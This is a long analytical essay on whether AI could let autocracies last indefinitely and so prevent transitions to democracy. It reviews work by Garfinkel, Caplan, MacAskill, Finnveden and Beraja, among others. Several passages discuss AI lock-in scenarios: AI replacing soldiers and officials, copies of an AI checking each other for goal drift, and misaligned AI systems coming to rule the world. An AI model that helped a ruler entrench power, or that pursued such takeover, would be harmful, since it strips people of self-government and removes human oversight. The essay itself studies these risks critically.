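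Acemoglu and Robinson's model explicitly sets aside the possibility that each citizen stays at home because they expect the others to. Surveillance works largely by making this coordination problem worse. Few of Treisman's cases fit the model's account of democratization as a deliberate concession. Acemoglu replies to such doubts that most transitions in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America took place during social unrest. Both Treisman and Acemoglu can be right, because unrest can bring down a ruler who never meant to concede anything. If AI made revolt hopeless, it would remove the pressure that leads rulers to concede and the unrest that brings down those who don't.

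### When rulers no longer need people

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used this theory for a much longer forecast in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Other trends have lasted two centuries and then reversed, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece and the witch hunts of early modern Europe. Democracy's recent spread is therefore weak evidence that it will last, unless the spread had a permanent cause.

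Garfinkel thinks industrialization was part of the cause, because it made democracy less threatening to elites and its absence more dangerous. Voters can divide up a landlord's estate fairly easily, but dividing a car factory would wreck it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit when taxes pay for schools. Industrialization also brought people together in cities and mass armies, where they could organize, and created long supply chains that unrest could disrupt.

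Full automation would undo most of this. Elites would gain nothing from educating people whose work they did not need, and strikes or resistance to conscription would have no effect. Many people might depend on welfare while others lived on investments, which would give voters a simple and attractive case for taking more from the rich. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialization and automation in which democracy can grow. If people and states still exist in 1,000 years, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

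That number is little more than an informed guess. Nobody has counted how many two-century trends reversed and how many continued, and Garfinkel warns that theories of democratization are very hard to confirm. The economic argument is better than the comparison with witch hunts because it specifies which conditions would have to change. It applies more strongly to countries that are still autocracies, because they have to be pushed or persuaded into becoming democracies, while an existing democracy can continue out of habit and because its institutions protect it.

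In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on the causes of democracy and reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because heavily armed populations are not generally more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people under Gaddafi but still needed NATO air power to help bring him down. In von Knebel's account, rulers shared power mostly because they needed willing soldiers, taxpayers to fund their wars, and educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws passed around the time of major wars.

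Von Knebel describes two ways automation could remove these reasons. On the economic path, inequality makes redistribution more expensive for elites just as they stop needing a skilled workforce. On the military path, drones replace conscripts and make revolts easier to suppress. Von Knebel considers the economic path the greater threat. The paper also mentions counterforces: rebels might get autonomous weapons, governments might still need citizens' taxes to pay for wars, and skilled people are still a bottleneck in AI development.

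The review covers only transitions that rulers started or helped along, so it contains little about revolutions. The military path has already lost much of its importance. Few of today's autocracies depend on mass conscription to survive, so even without drones, rulers have little reason to grant the vote in return for military service. The need for educated workers is more important, since nearly every modern economy still relies on them.

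Oil states show how a government behaves when its income does not come from its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that states living off AI revenue would lose their reason to look after citizens, as oil states have. It exaggerates in claiming that most citizens of oil states live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Von Knebel expects some automated autocracies to pay for basic services, as the Gulf states do, and thinks these might be the most stable because they would have popular support. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Income that doesn't depend on workers may therefore do more to prevent new democracies than to end existing ones.

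### The dictator's dilemma

If most transitions involved a ruler's mistake, as Treisman argues, a good adviser could keep many autocrats in power. Pinochet probably would not have held a fair referendum in 1988 if he had known he would lose. Rulers rely on subordinates for bad news, and those subordinates have reasons to hide it. AI could bypass them by analyzing complaints, prices and private messages directly, and could forecast whether a concession would calm a protest or encourage it. Von Knebel notes that the Soviet Union suffered because it could not process enough information centrally, and that AI could turn centralized data into an advantage.

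The more people fear a ruler, the less they say what they think, and the less the ruler knows about threats. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang applies this "dictator's dilemma" to AI, arguing that repression leaves less useful information in the data AI learns from, so the systems perform worse where repression is harsher.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) describes a test in which Yang scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, with a model that a Chinese company used to detect political sensitivity. The model's accuracy fell most in crises, when people suddenly wrote things they had kept to themselves, and more data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Chinese users also invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones, which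 makes it harder for censorship systems to recognize dissent (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

A censor can partly solve this problem with foreign data. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* finds that data from democracies provides valuable information for AI that autocracies use for repression. Carnegie agrees that posts from X or Facebook could help, but notes that this approach has limits. Today's large language models have learned from text written all over the world, and a censor can tell them in plain words what to look for, so they should be much better than older systems at recognizing a kind of criticism that has never appeared on Weibo.

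AI surveillance tools cannot read opinions that nobody expresses. A ruler may know everything that people write and still not know how many would join a protest if it looked safe. Data on movements, purchases and internet searches may reveal more than public posts, because people find it harder to fake everything they do. But much of that data shows only who is unhappy, and not all unhappy people would risk protesting.

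Officials can corrupt the data as well. In 2022, local officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the case to show how easily officials could misuse an automated system. The false codes would also have misled anyone in Beijing who took them for medical information.

A ruler can also come to believe AI that repeats the regime's own views. Farrell, Newman and Wallace warn in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. If officials train a system on approved statistics and opinions, it will tend to confirm them, and the ruler may trust the answer because it comes from a machine. A ruler who punishes ministers for bad news may also order engineers to change a model that produces it.

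Repression and bad decisions can reinforce each other even without AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator for whom repression reduces the immediate threat but makes losing power more dangerous. The dictator therefore chooses advisers for loyalty over competence, and makes more mistakes. An AI adviser that was both competent and loyal would end this trade-off. But if AI made repression easier and the dictator still relied on loyal but incompetent ministers, he could make even more mistakes.

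Better information would probably prevent some of rulers' mistakes. It would help most when they misjudge how much support they have, as in Chile, and least when they ignore an obvious danger, as Perón did when he made enemies by quarreling with the Catholic Church.

### Outside pressure

Democracies have influenced autocracies by offering or withholding trade and alliances, and occasionally by defeating them in war. A large lead in AI would strengthen all of these tools. Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should secure such a lead, partly by denying advanced chips to its rivals. The coalition would then use its military superiority as a threat, and access to AI as a reward for countries that supported its strategy. Amodei does not assume that technology will produce this outcome by itself. "If we want AI to favor democracy," he writes, "we are going to have to fight"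 (quoted in *One Person, One Bot*, 2025).

AI could also weaken outside pressure, because autocracies can supply each other with the technology. The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* describes China as a key supplier of AI technology to authoritarian governments and says these exports are part of China's geopolitical strategy. A ruler who can buy surveillance systems from China has less reason to accept conditions from the United States or the European Union.

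The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they are now only months behind the best models that American companies offer to the public. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Even the government of a poor autocracy with no AI industry can use the Chinese models.

Keeping the newest AI models from autocracies for a few months would do little to limit surveillance and censorship or protect dissidents, because a model does not have to be the best in the world to read messages and summarize a person's contacts. A democratic lead matters more for war and economic growth, where results depend on how many copies of a model a country can run, and therefore on its supply of chips. Democracies could use export controls on chips to keep some influence over autocracies that want to automate their armies or economies, even if they lose most of their influence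 over those that want only to watch their people.

### How AI could make autocracies less secure

AI could also endanger the rulers who use it, for example if they lose control of it. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI creates a form of power that law and states cannot hold to account, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies. Veitch compares this with a stock market crash or air pollution, which even the strictest autocracy cannot stop at its border.

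The comparison shows that autocracies risk losing control to AI, but not that their risk is greater than that of democracies. An autocracy might be at greater risk if one order could give AI control of the whole government, with no court or newspaper to object, but at less risk if its ruler feared rivals enough to restrict every powerful AI system. Losing control to AI would not lead to free elections in either case, so this risk is a poor reason to expect more transitions to democracy.

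Jobless citizens are a more direct threat to an autocrat. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that revolt is most likely when people have little to lose, for example in a recession. If AI eliminated millions of jobs and no new ones replaced them, the effect could resemble a permanent recession. Unemployed people would also have more time to protest, and many soldiers would have unemployed relatives.

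Automation is more dangerous for a ruler if AI replaces workers before it replaces soldiers and police. The ruler would then face an angry population while still needing people to control it, and the chance of a transition could be higher than it is now, at least for a few years. The chance might never rise if security forces are automated first, or if the government taxes AI companies and pays its people enough to live on. AI has so far advanced faster in office work than in physical work, which gives some reason to expect that workers will be replaced first, although drones are also improving quickly.

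Autocrats could also fall behind by restricting AI too much. A ruler who fears uncensored answers may keep useful systems away from companies and scientists, which could weaken the economy and leave less money for police and supporters. Truex mentions a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article arguing that AI is bound to subvert communism. Political censorship can also interfere with ordinary tasks. Pan said that when she asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation once its answer mentioned Mao Zedong.

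Such failures are irritating, but they have not left Chinese developers far behind the frontier. Pan and Roberts both think Chinese models perform very well on most questions outside politics. A lag of some months is too short to slow China's growth much. An autocracy that shut out AI almost completely would lose more growth, but poverty alone might not bring it down. North Korea has kept nearly all its people off the global internet and has been poor for decades, and the same family still rules it.

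## Could an autocracy last indefinitely?

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, which is already longer than the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union. AI might help such a regime last for centuries, or it might only give an ordinary autocrat another twenty years in office. Much of the writing on permanent rule concerns something more extreme than either, a single totalitarian state that rules the world. (A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that demands complete submission to the state from everyone.)

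| Outcome | What it requires | What happens to transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some autocracies last decades longer | Better surveillance and fewer mistakes by rulers | They become rarer or later |
| Every present autocracy lasts indefinitely | Each regime survives revolts, successions and foreign pressure for good | They stop |
| One totalitarian state rules the world | Conquest or the capture of a world government, then permanent control | They stop, and today's democracies disappear too |

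Future transitions to democracy are lost if some autocracies last a few decades longer, and all such transitions would be lost if every autocracy lasted indefinitely. Neither outcome requires a world state, so arguments about a world state apply only in part to countries such as Egypt or Vietnam.

### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about permanent totalitarianism in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In extracts published on Econlib in 2005, he asks whether past totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people live fairly normal lives and began to free the economy.

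Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession. In a later Econlib post (2010), he blames the Soviet collapse on a generation of "half-hearted Communists" and claims that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could hide the outside world from its future leaders, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore sees two great dangers: technology that solves the succession problem, and a world government, which would have no rivals.

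These cases are better evidence of how terror ends than of how democracy begins. China became much less repressive after Mao but has remained a closed autocracy. In Treisman's data, giving power to a secret reformer or a weak defender of the regime contributed to only 8 percent of transitions. North Korea fell far behind the richer democracy on its border, but the regime survived and has passed power from father to son twice. Isolation may therefore be less dangerous for a regime than Caplan suggests, at least if a powerful neighbor doesn't want it to collapse.

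AI could remove death as a cause of political change, either by speeding up medical advances that extend rulers' lives or by acting for a ruler who has died. Longer lives alone would make little difference to most autocracies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

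Eliminating death would lengthen reigns much more if AI also protected rulers against coups and revolts. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 6 percent chance of being overthrown and a 2 percent chance of dying. The average reign is then 1/0.08, or 12.5 years. Without the risk of death, it would be about 17 years, a gain close to Sandberg's figure of four years. If AI cut the chance of overthrow to 0.5 percent, the average reign would be 40 years with the risk of death and 200 years without it.

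### How AI could preserve and enforce a goal

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues the same goal for millions of years, but they mostly leave open how likely anyone is to build one. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person.

The institution would first have to store its goal exactly. A written constitution can't do this, because later readers disagree about what it means in situations its writers never imagined. An AI system that had discussed a wide variety of such situations with the founders could judge new ones much as they would have. In the Forethought essay that introduced "lock-in escape velocity", MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution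 means.

Copies protect the stored system against damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, as small hardware faults usually are. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

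Next, AI would have to take over the work of the army, the police and the administration, so that the institution no longer depended on people who might refuse orders. The AI would also have to pursue the institution's goals, and ensuring that it does is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved this problem, but think that an easier version would be enough. The AI would need only roughly human ability, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to align it because it could forbid competing systems. The AI's goals would also only have to be close to the founders' goals. A founder might prefer a single imperfect handover to an AI over an imperfect handover in every generation.

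Error correction doesn't stop a mind from changing as it learns. An AI system that governs for decades will meet new facts and arguments, and these may shift its goals, as they do in people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks:

- For important decisions, the institution starts fresh copies of the original AI system, gives them the evidence in different orders and compares their answers.
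- It regularly resets systems that do routine work to a state it has already tested.
- Systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot, and look for conclusions that the original would have rejected.
- If an idea keeps causing trouble, the institution forbids its systems to consider it. In the extreme case, it stops all progress in philosophy and technology.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. They consider their arguments about storing goals and defending a dominant institution solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift.

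The argument's assumption of dominance is the biggest obstacle to applying it to an ordinary autocracy. Belarus could store a constitution in an AI system as securely as a world government could, but it could not stop other countries from inventing better weapons. It also could not halt its own technological progress without falling behind, which is Caplan's dilemma again. Only a state without serious rivals could safely use stagnation to prevent drift.

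### Permanent rule in a single country

MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a regime would never need a successor to Stalin, and it would have no officers with a different background or ideology. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that each copy of a person could care about its own happiness and come into conflict with the others, so the regime might still have power struggles.

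A ruler could also design the next generation. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks people will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. Subjects designed to support a ruler would do so sincerely, so the ruler would not need to watch them. Surveillance, by contrast, can stop people from organizing but leaves many of them wanting a different government.

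None of this would protect a country from foreign armies, so MacAskill's condition for lasting lock-in is dominance or a stable share of world power. Many countries could keep their shares at once if defense became permanently much easier than attack. Castles and trenches favored defenders until new weapons overcame them. MacAskill thinks very advanced technology might make the defender's advantage last, most plausibly between settled star systems.

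Countries could also sign treaties that AI systems enforce on both sides. MacAskill presents such treaties mainly as a way to avoid war and economic conflict, but two autocracies could also use them to guarantee each other's regimes.

Even if every country could defend itself against foreign attack forever, all of them would keep their current form of government only if democracies also protected themselves from within. Finnveden and colleagues note that liberal democracy may need some of this stability to survive in the long run. AI that enforced free elections could make a democracy as hard to overthrow as an autocracy that used AI to prevent them. But citizens might reasonably hesitate to give an AI system that much power. If democracies held back and autocracies didn't, the result would be closer to a world where democracies can become autocracies but not the reverse.

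Small autocracies would have more trouble lasting indefinitely than large ones. The communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell within months of each other once Soviet control ended. A small autocracy that relies on China for its AI and its defense could be just as vulnerable to a change of policy in Beijing.

### How ten secure years could become a thousand

A regime could achieve permanent control gradually. In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", leaders use a short period of security to prepare a longer one. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this gradual approach is easier because the regime can spread the cost over time, begin before all the necessary technology exists, and decide later exactly what it wants to preserve.

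Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table compares three imaginary regimes, each with a 10 percent risk in its first ten years. If each period is twice as long as the one before (10 years, then 20, then 40), seven periods total 1,270 years.

| Later risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 1,270 years | Chance of lasting forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
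| 10% in every ten years | About 1 in 650,000 | 0 |
| 10% in each period, while the periods double | 48% | 0 |
| Half the previous risk in each period, while the periods double | 81% | 81% |

An autocracy whose risk of ending never falls will almost certainly end within a few centuries. If the risk stays the same over successive periods, each twice as long as the last, the regime will still end eventually, although its people might wait a thousand years. It has a real chance of lasting forever only if the risk in each new period also shrinks fast enough that the sum of the risks is finite.

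MacAskill thinks that escape velocity may already be possible, because AGI could arrive within the ten or twenty years that a well-entrenched leader can expect to rule. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that wars and shifts of power might speed up along with technology, so that a single year would bring a great deal of turmoil. Staying in power for ten years would then be much harder than it is now. They expect this danger to make leaders invest more in stability, but some leaders would probably fall before that investment made them secure.

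### Where the argument could fail

Rival states are the main obstacle to world domination. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower because it would threaten them all. This resistance might be weaker than he expects, since autocracies often help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. It would also do little for people whose rulers had no ambitions abroad, because few governments would risk a war to bring free elections to a country such as Turkmenistan.

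AI might also fail to obey the ruler. That would end the ruler's plan but probably wouldn't bring back ordinary politics. Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment proves impossible, or nobody solves it in time, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world. Everyone, including people in autocracies, would then lose their chance of democracy.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi dispute the idea of government without people. They compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize relations between people, and deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". On this view, a regime that used AI would still depend on officials who could disobey or quietly reinterpret its orders. The objection applies to the AI that ministries use today, but it is weaker against AGI as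 Finnveden and colleagues define it, because a system that can do every task a person can do could also do an official's job. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone will build such a system.

MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later change their mind and give up power. But he thinks careful reflection is less likely under a dictatorship, because nobody can make a dictator answer opposing arguments. Over a very long reign, though, even a small chance adds up. A ruler with a 0.1 percent chance of giving up power each year would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within 1,000 years.

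To remove that chance, rulers would have to alter their own minds so that their beliefs could never change, or give an AI system the power to overrule them. Some fanatics might do this, but Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not change later.

New technology has often upset old regimes and beliefs, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Inventions would stop causing upheaval once people had discovered nearly everything. This explains how change could end, but not when, and until then each new technology could threaten the regime.

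MacAskill assumes that AGI will cause an explosion of technological progress and take society through many of these changes within years or decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which it transforms society will depend on how fast people and organizations change. An army or a ministry would need years to reorganize around AI, and the ruler would still need soldiers and officials in the meantime. Autocrats can override some of the regulations and professional norms that slow the use of AI in democracies, but they will find it harder to override generals who don't want machines to replace them.

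Slow institutions would therefore delay permanent rule, and some autocracies might become democracies in the meantime. But slow institutions would not prevent the milder kinds of foreclosure, because police can use AI to find protest organizers without first reorganizing around it.

### What the probability estimates cover

No published estimate discussed here gives the chance that today's autocracies will last indefinitely. The most quoted figures refer to a world state or to the long-term future in general.

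80,000 Hours estimates the risk of permanent entrenchment over about the next century by multiplying three rough guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology will make it possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group will then try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will achieve a decisive advantage over rivals and succeed. The result is about 0.3 percent, or 1 in 330. An earlier version of the article, which 80,000 Hours updated after feedback, apparently put the risk of permanent world rule at about 1 in 30,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of about ninety, which is a good reason not to rely much on either.

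An early reader agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control the whole world, but thought there might be more than a 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control a significant part of humanity's future. An alliance of autocracies might keep its present share of the world economy if nobody could conquer it. Such partial control is closer to the outcome that matters for foreclosure than control of the whole world.

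The 80,000 Hours calculation also gives a higher figure for that outcome if its inputs are changed. A 25 percent chance that anyone tries looks low, since autocrats normally try to stay in power. If an attempt were certain, the result would be 1.25 percent. An autocracy that only wanted to survive at home would not need a decisive advantage over its rivals. If its chance of success were therefore 20 percent instead of 5, the two changes together would raise the result to 5 percent, sixteen times the original figure. The new inputs are guesses too, and 5 percent would be the chance of permanent rule in at least one country, a far smaller outcome than permanent rule in all 92 autocracies.

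Caplan also estimates 5 percent, but his figure, as he explains on Econlib (2008), is the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He raises it to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number doesn't fall at all. If these were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate would imply about a 20 percent chance of a single world state. Caplan is therefore worried mostly about political unification, and his figures are of little use for assessing a world of many separate autocracies.

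Caplan's estimate also depends on who would control genetic screening for personality if it became cheap and accurate. The estimate falls to 3 percent if parents are free to choose and rises to 10 percent if the government regulates screening extensively.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. If the future will be either good or bad, with equal chances today, a one-third fall would move the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, by 2100. A global dictatorship could cause such a shift, but so could the way countries divide up resources in space, so his figure is not the probability of any single event.

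### Keeping exits open

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, for example after 20 years. If AI makes society change much faster, the limit could instead be a fixed amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

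Expiry dates on political office often work. Most leaders in Little and Meng's data who reached a term limit did not stay in office past it. Courts, parties, soldiers or voters were able to enforce those limits, but a ruler with an automated army could ignore them. An expiry date therefore has to be in place, with someone able to enforce it, before such an army exists.

Short commitments could also turn into long ones. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the leading country could pause advanced AI development for one month and then decide whether to extend the pause. Similarly, a global convention could adopt a constitution for one year while it worked on a better one. A commenter objected that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could become a gradual lock-in. The danger is smaller if renewal requires the consent of people who could realistically refuse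 it.

Other proposals target autocracies directly. Forethought recommends communication tools that are hard to censor even with advanced AI, export controls, and better security against the theft of AI models. MacAskill would also discourage American companies from building huge data centers in autocratic countries. He suggests that several countries develop AGI together, or that democracies outside the United States take a larger part in making advanced chips, to prevent any one country from dominating the world. Caplan would be wary of joint development if it led toward world government, because he thinks uniting against global threats may be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

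Some ways of making AI safer could entrench an autocracy. MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone if the United States credibly promised to share the benefits and protect China's sovereignty. Such a deal could prevent a dangerous race, but it could also permanently remove foreign pressure on the Chinese Communist Party, which rules about 1.4 billion people. An expiry date on the promise would make a later transition to democracy more likely, but it would also give China's leaders less reason to sign.

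## Statistical studies of AI and the survival of autocracies

Estimating how many transitions AI prevents requires knowing how much it lowers an autocracy's yearly chance of becoming a democracy. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to observe, such as democracy scores, protests, police purchases and how long regimes last. Their results generally suggest that digital technology helps autocrats, but the evidence that it keeps regimes in power is much weaker than the evidence that it reduces unrest.

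### Ten years of technology and democracy

Chu and colleagues come closest to testing the claim. They link AI and communication technology to weaker democracy over the past decade and offer a mathematical model of the cause. In the model, the side whose other resources combine better with the technology gains more. They call this "technology complementarity".

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler's strength is 100 and civil society's is 80, a ratio of 1.25. A technology that adds 20 to each side lowers the ratio to 1.2. But the ruler can also apply the technology to tax, health and police records. If the ruler therefore gains 50 while civil society gains only 20, the ratio rises to 1.5.

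Chu and colleagues prove that if rulers have this advantage in data, better technology gives them more control over civil society in autocracies and fragile democracies. The proof does not establish that rulers have the advantage. That assumption is plausible for surveillance, where a ruler needs records about particular people. It is less plausible for organizing a protest or publishing a video of police violence, which people can do without a government database.

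The study combines AI with communication technology, which could hide that the two work in opposite directions. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya found in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021) that mobile internet lowered people's opinion of their governments, but only where governments didn't censor it. A combined measure could therefore show harm to democracy that comes mostly from censorship rather than AI.

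The worldwide decline of democracy is another possible explanation. If every country adopted more technology while democracy declined for unrelated reasons, the two would still be correlated. Comparing countries within the same year would remove the shared trend, but it would not remove causes that differ from country to country. For example, a president who plans to stay in office illegally may buy surveillance systems and fill the courts with loyalists in the same year. Democracy would then decline even if the surveillance systems never worked.

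Chu and colleagues' title refers to democratization, but they also use their model to explain recent setbacks in fragile democracies. Those setbacks affect how often democracies become autocracies, and are little evidence of how many autocracies would otherwise have become democracies.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided several of these problems by studying one technology in one country. They asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial recognition companies, and found about 28,000 contracts in which police and other security agencies had bought from these companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had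 to cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with a database of news reports that recorded 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020.

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) had about 18 more incidents in a quarter (one standard deviation), purchases in the next quarter were higher by roughly 0.7 of a contract (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7.

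Something else, such as a growing local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore isolated the part of unrest they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people come out on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it should have little effect on what the police buy three months later. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations. This method gave a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on how the computer randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24.

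Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is early evidence on defection, since a force with fewer patrol officers has fewer people who might refuse to act against a crowd. But the police had only slowed their hiring and were still far from being able to operate without people.

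It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so places with more AI could have more unrest even if the AI reduces it. To get around this problem, Beraja and colleagues measured how strongly unrest responded to weather that usually accompanies it. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in this weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, unrest rose by about 0.69, or a quarter less. A similarly large increase in the combined stock of AI and cameras cut the response by more than half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect.

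When the weather is average, one standard deviation more AI is associated in the same model with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about 0.15 fewer incidents every three months, compared with an average of 2.4. This estimate is not statistically significant once the model controls for population. It is probably too low, because police buy AI for places prone to unrest. The study shows that AI weakened the response to one trigger of unrest. It does not show that AI reduced unrest overall by a quarter, and the total reduction is unknown.

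The reduction of a quarter is only just significant in the simplest version of the model, and somewhat clearer in versions that allow for population. To check whether the reduction came from policing, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect. But both estimates, 0.23 for police AI and 0.04 for other AI, are imprecise. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12, so chance could explain a gap of 0.18.

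About a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were milder, either demands, such as for material aid, or threats, such as to boycott. The results were similar for all three kinds, so censorship of the most sensitive news is less likely to explain them.

No Chinese prefecture could have become a democracy by itself, so the study cannot show that AI prevented a transition. Beraja and colleagues write that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI "(yet)".

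They also found that police contracts helped the companies improve. Within two years of winning their first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 percent more software. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in China may therefore have made surveillance technology better and more available to autocrats elsewhere.

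### Who buys surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company websites, news reports and an earlier Carnegie Endowment list, and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which a company sold surveillance AI, chiefly facial recognition, to another country. China was the largest exporter, though its 250 deals were only about 15 percent of the total. The United States was second with 215.

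The next table gives the average number of deals for each importing country.

| Exporter | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| China's share of all deals | 9% | 26% |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems. Beraja and colleagues still conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, because they compare these imports with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. These countries buy relatively little of those technologies but a relatively large amount of surveillance AI. China's exports of surveillance AI go disproportionately to them, but American exports do not.

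Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Their purchases were not already rising before the unrest, and their imports of other advanced technology from China did not increase with it. Mature democracies showed no similar pattern. This is fairly good evidence that some rulers buy surveillance AI because they feel threatened.

Evidence that the systems helped these governments is much weaker. The purchases coincided with a wider decline in political institutions, but a government threatened by protests may buy cameras, arrest journalists and change the election law within a few months. The arrests and the new law might have been enough on their own. A company's announcement also shows only that it made a sale, and the system may have arrived late or never worked properly.

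The study groups weak democracies with autocracies, so its results do not show how much of the pattern comes from each. A successful system could prevent a transition to democracy in an autocracy, or help an elected leader end democracy in a weak democracy. Both outcomes are relevant to whether countries move into autocracy without moving back, but only the first is the loss of a future transition to democracy.

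### Digital repression and regime survival

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, studied how long regimes last. They define digital repression as the use of new technology, mainly the internet, social media and AI, to repress citizens and keep political control. It includes surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and floods of misleading posts. Their data come from the Digital Society Project, which surveys experts on each country.

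They explain why such tools could matter more for ordinary autocracies than for the most powerful ones. East Germany had about one spy for every 66 citizens, and few autocracies could ever have recruited, trained and armed a force of that size. Today a government can buy the technology abroad and train a small group of officials to use it.

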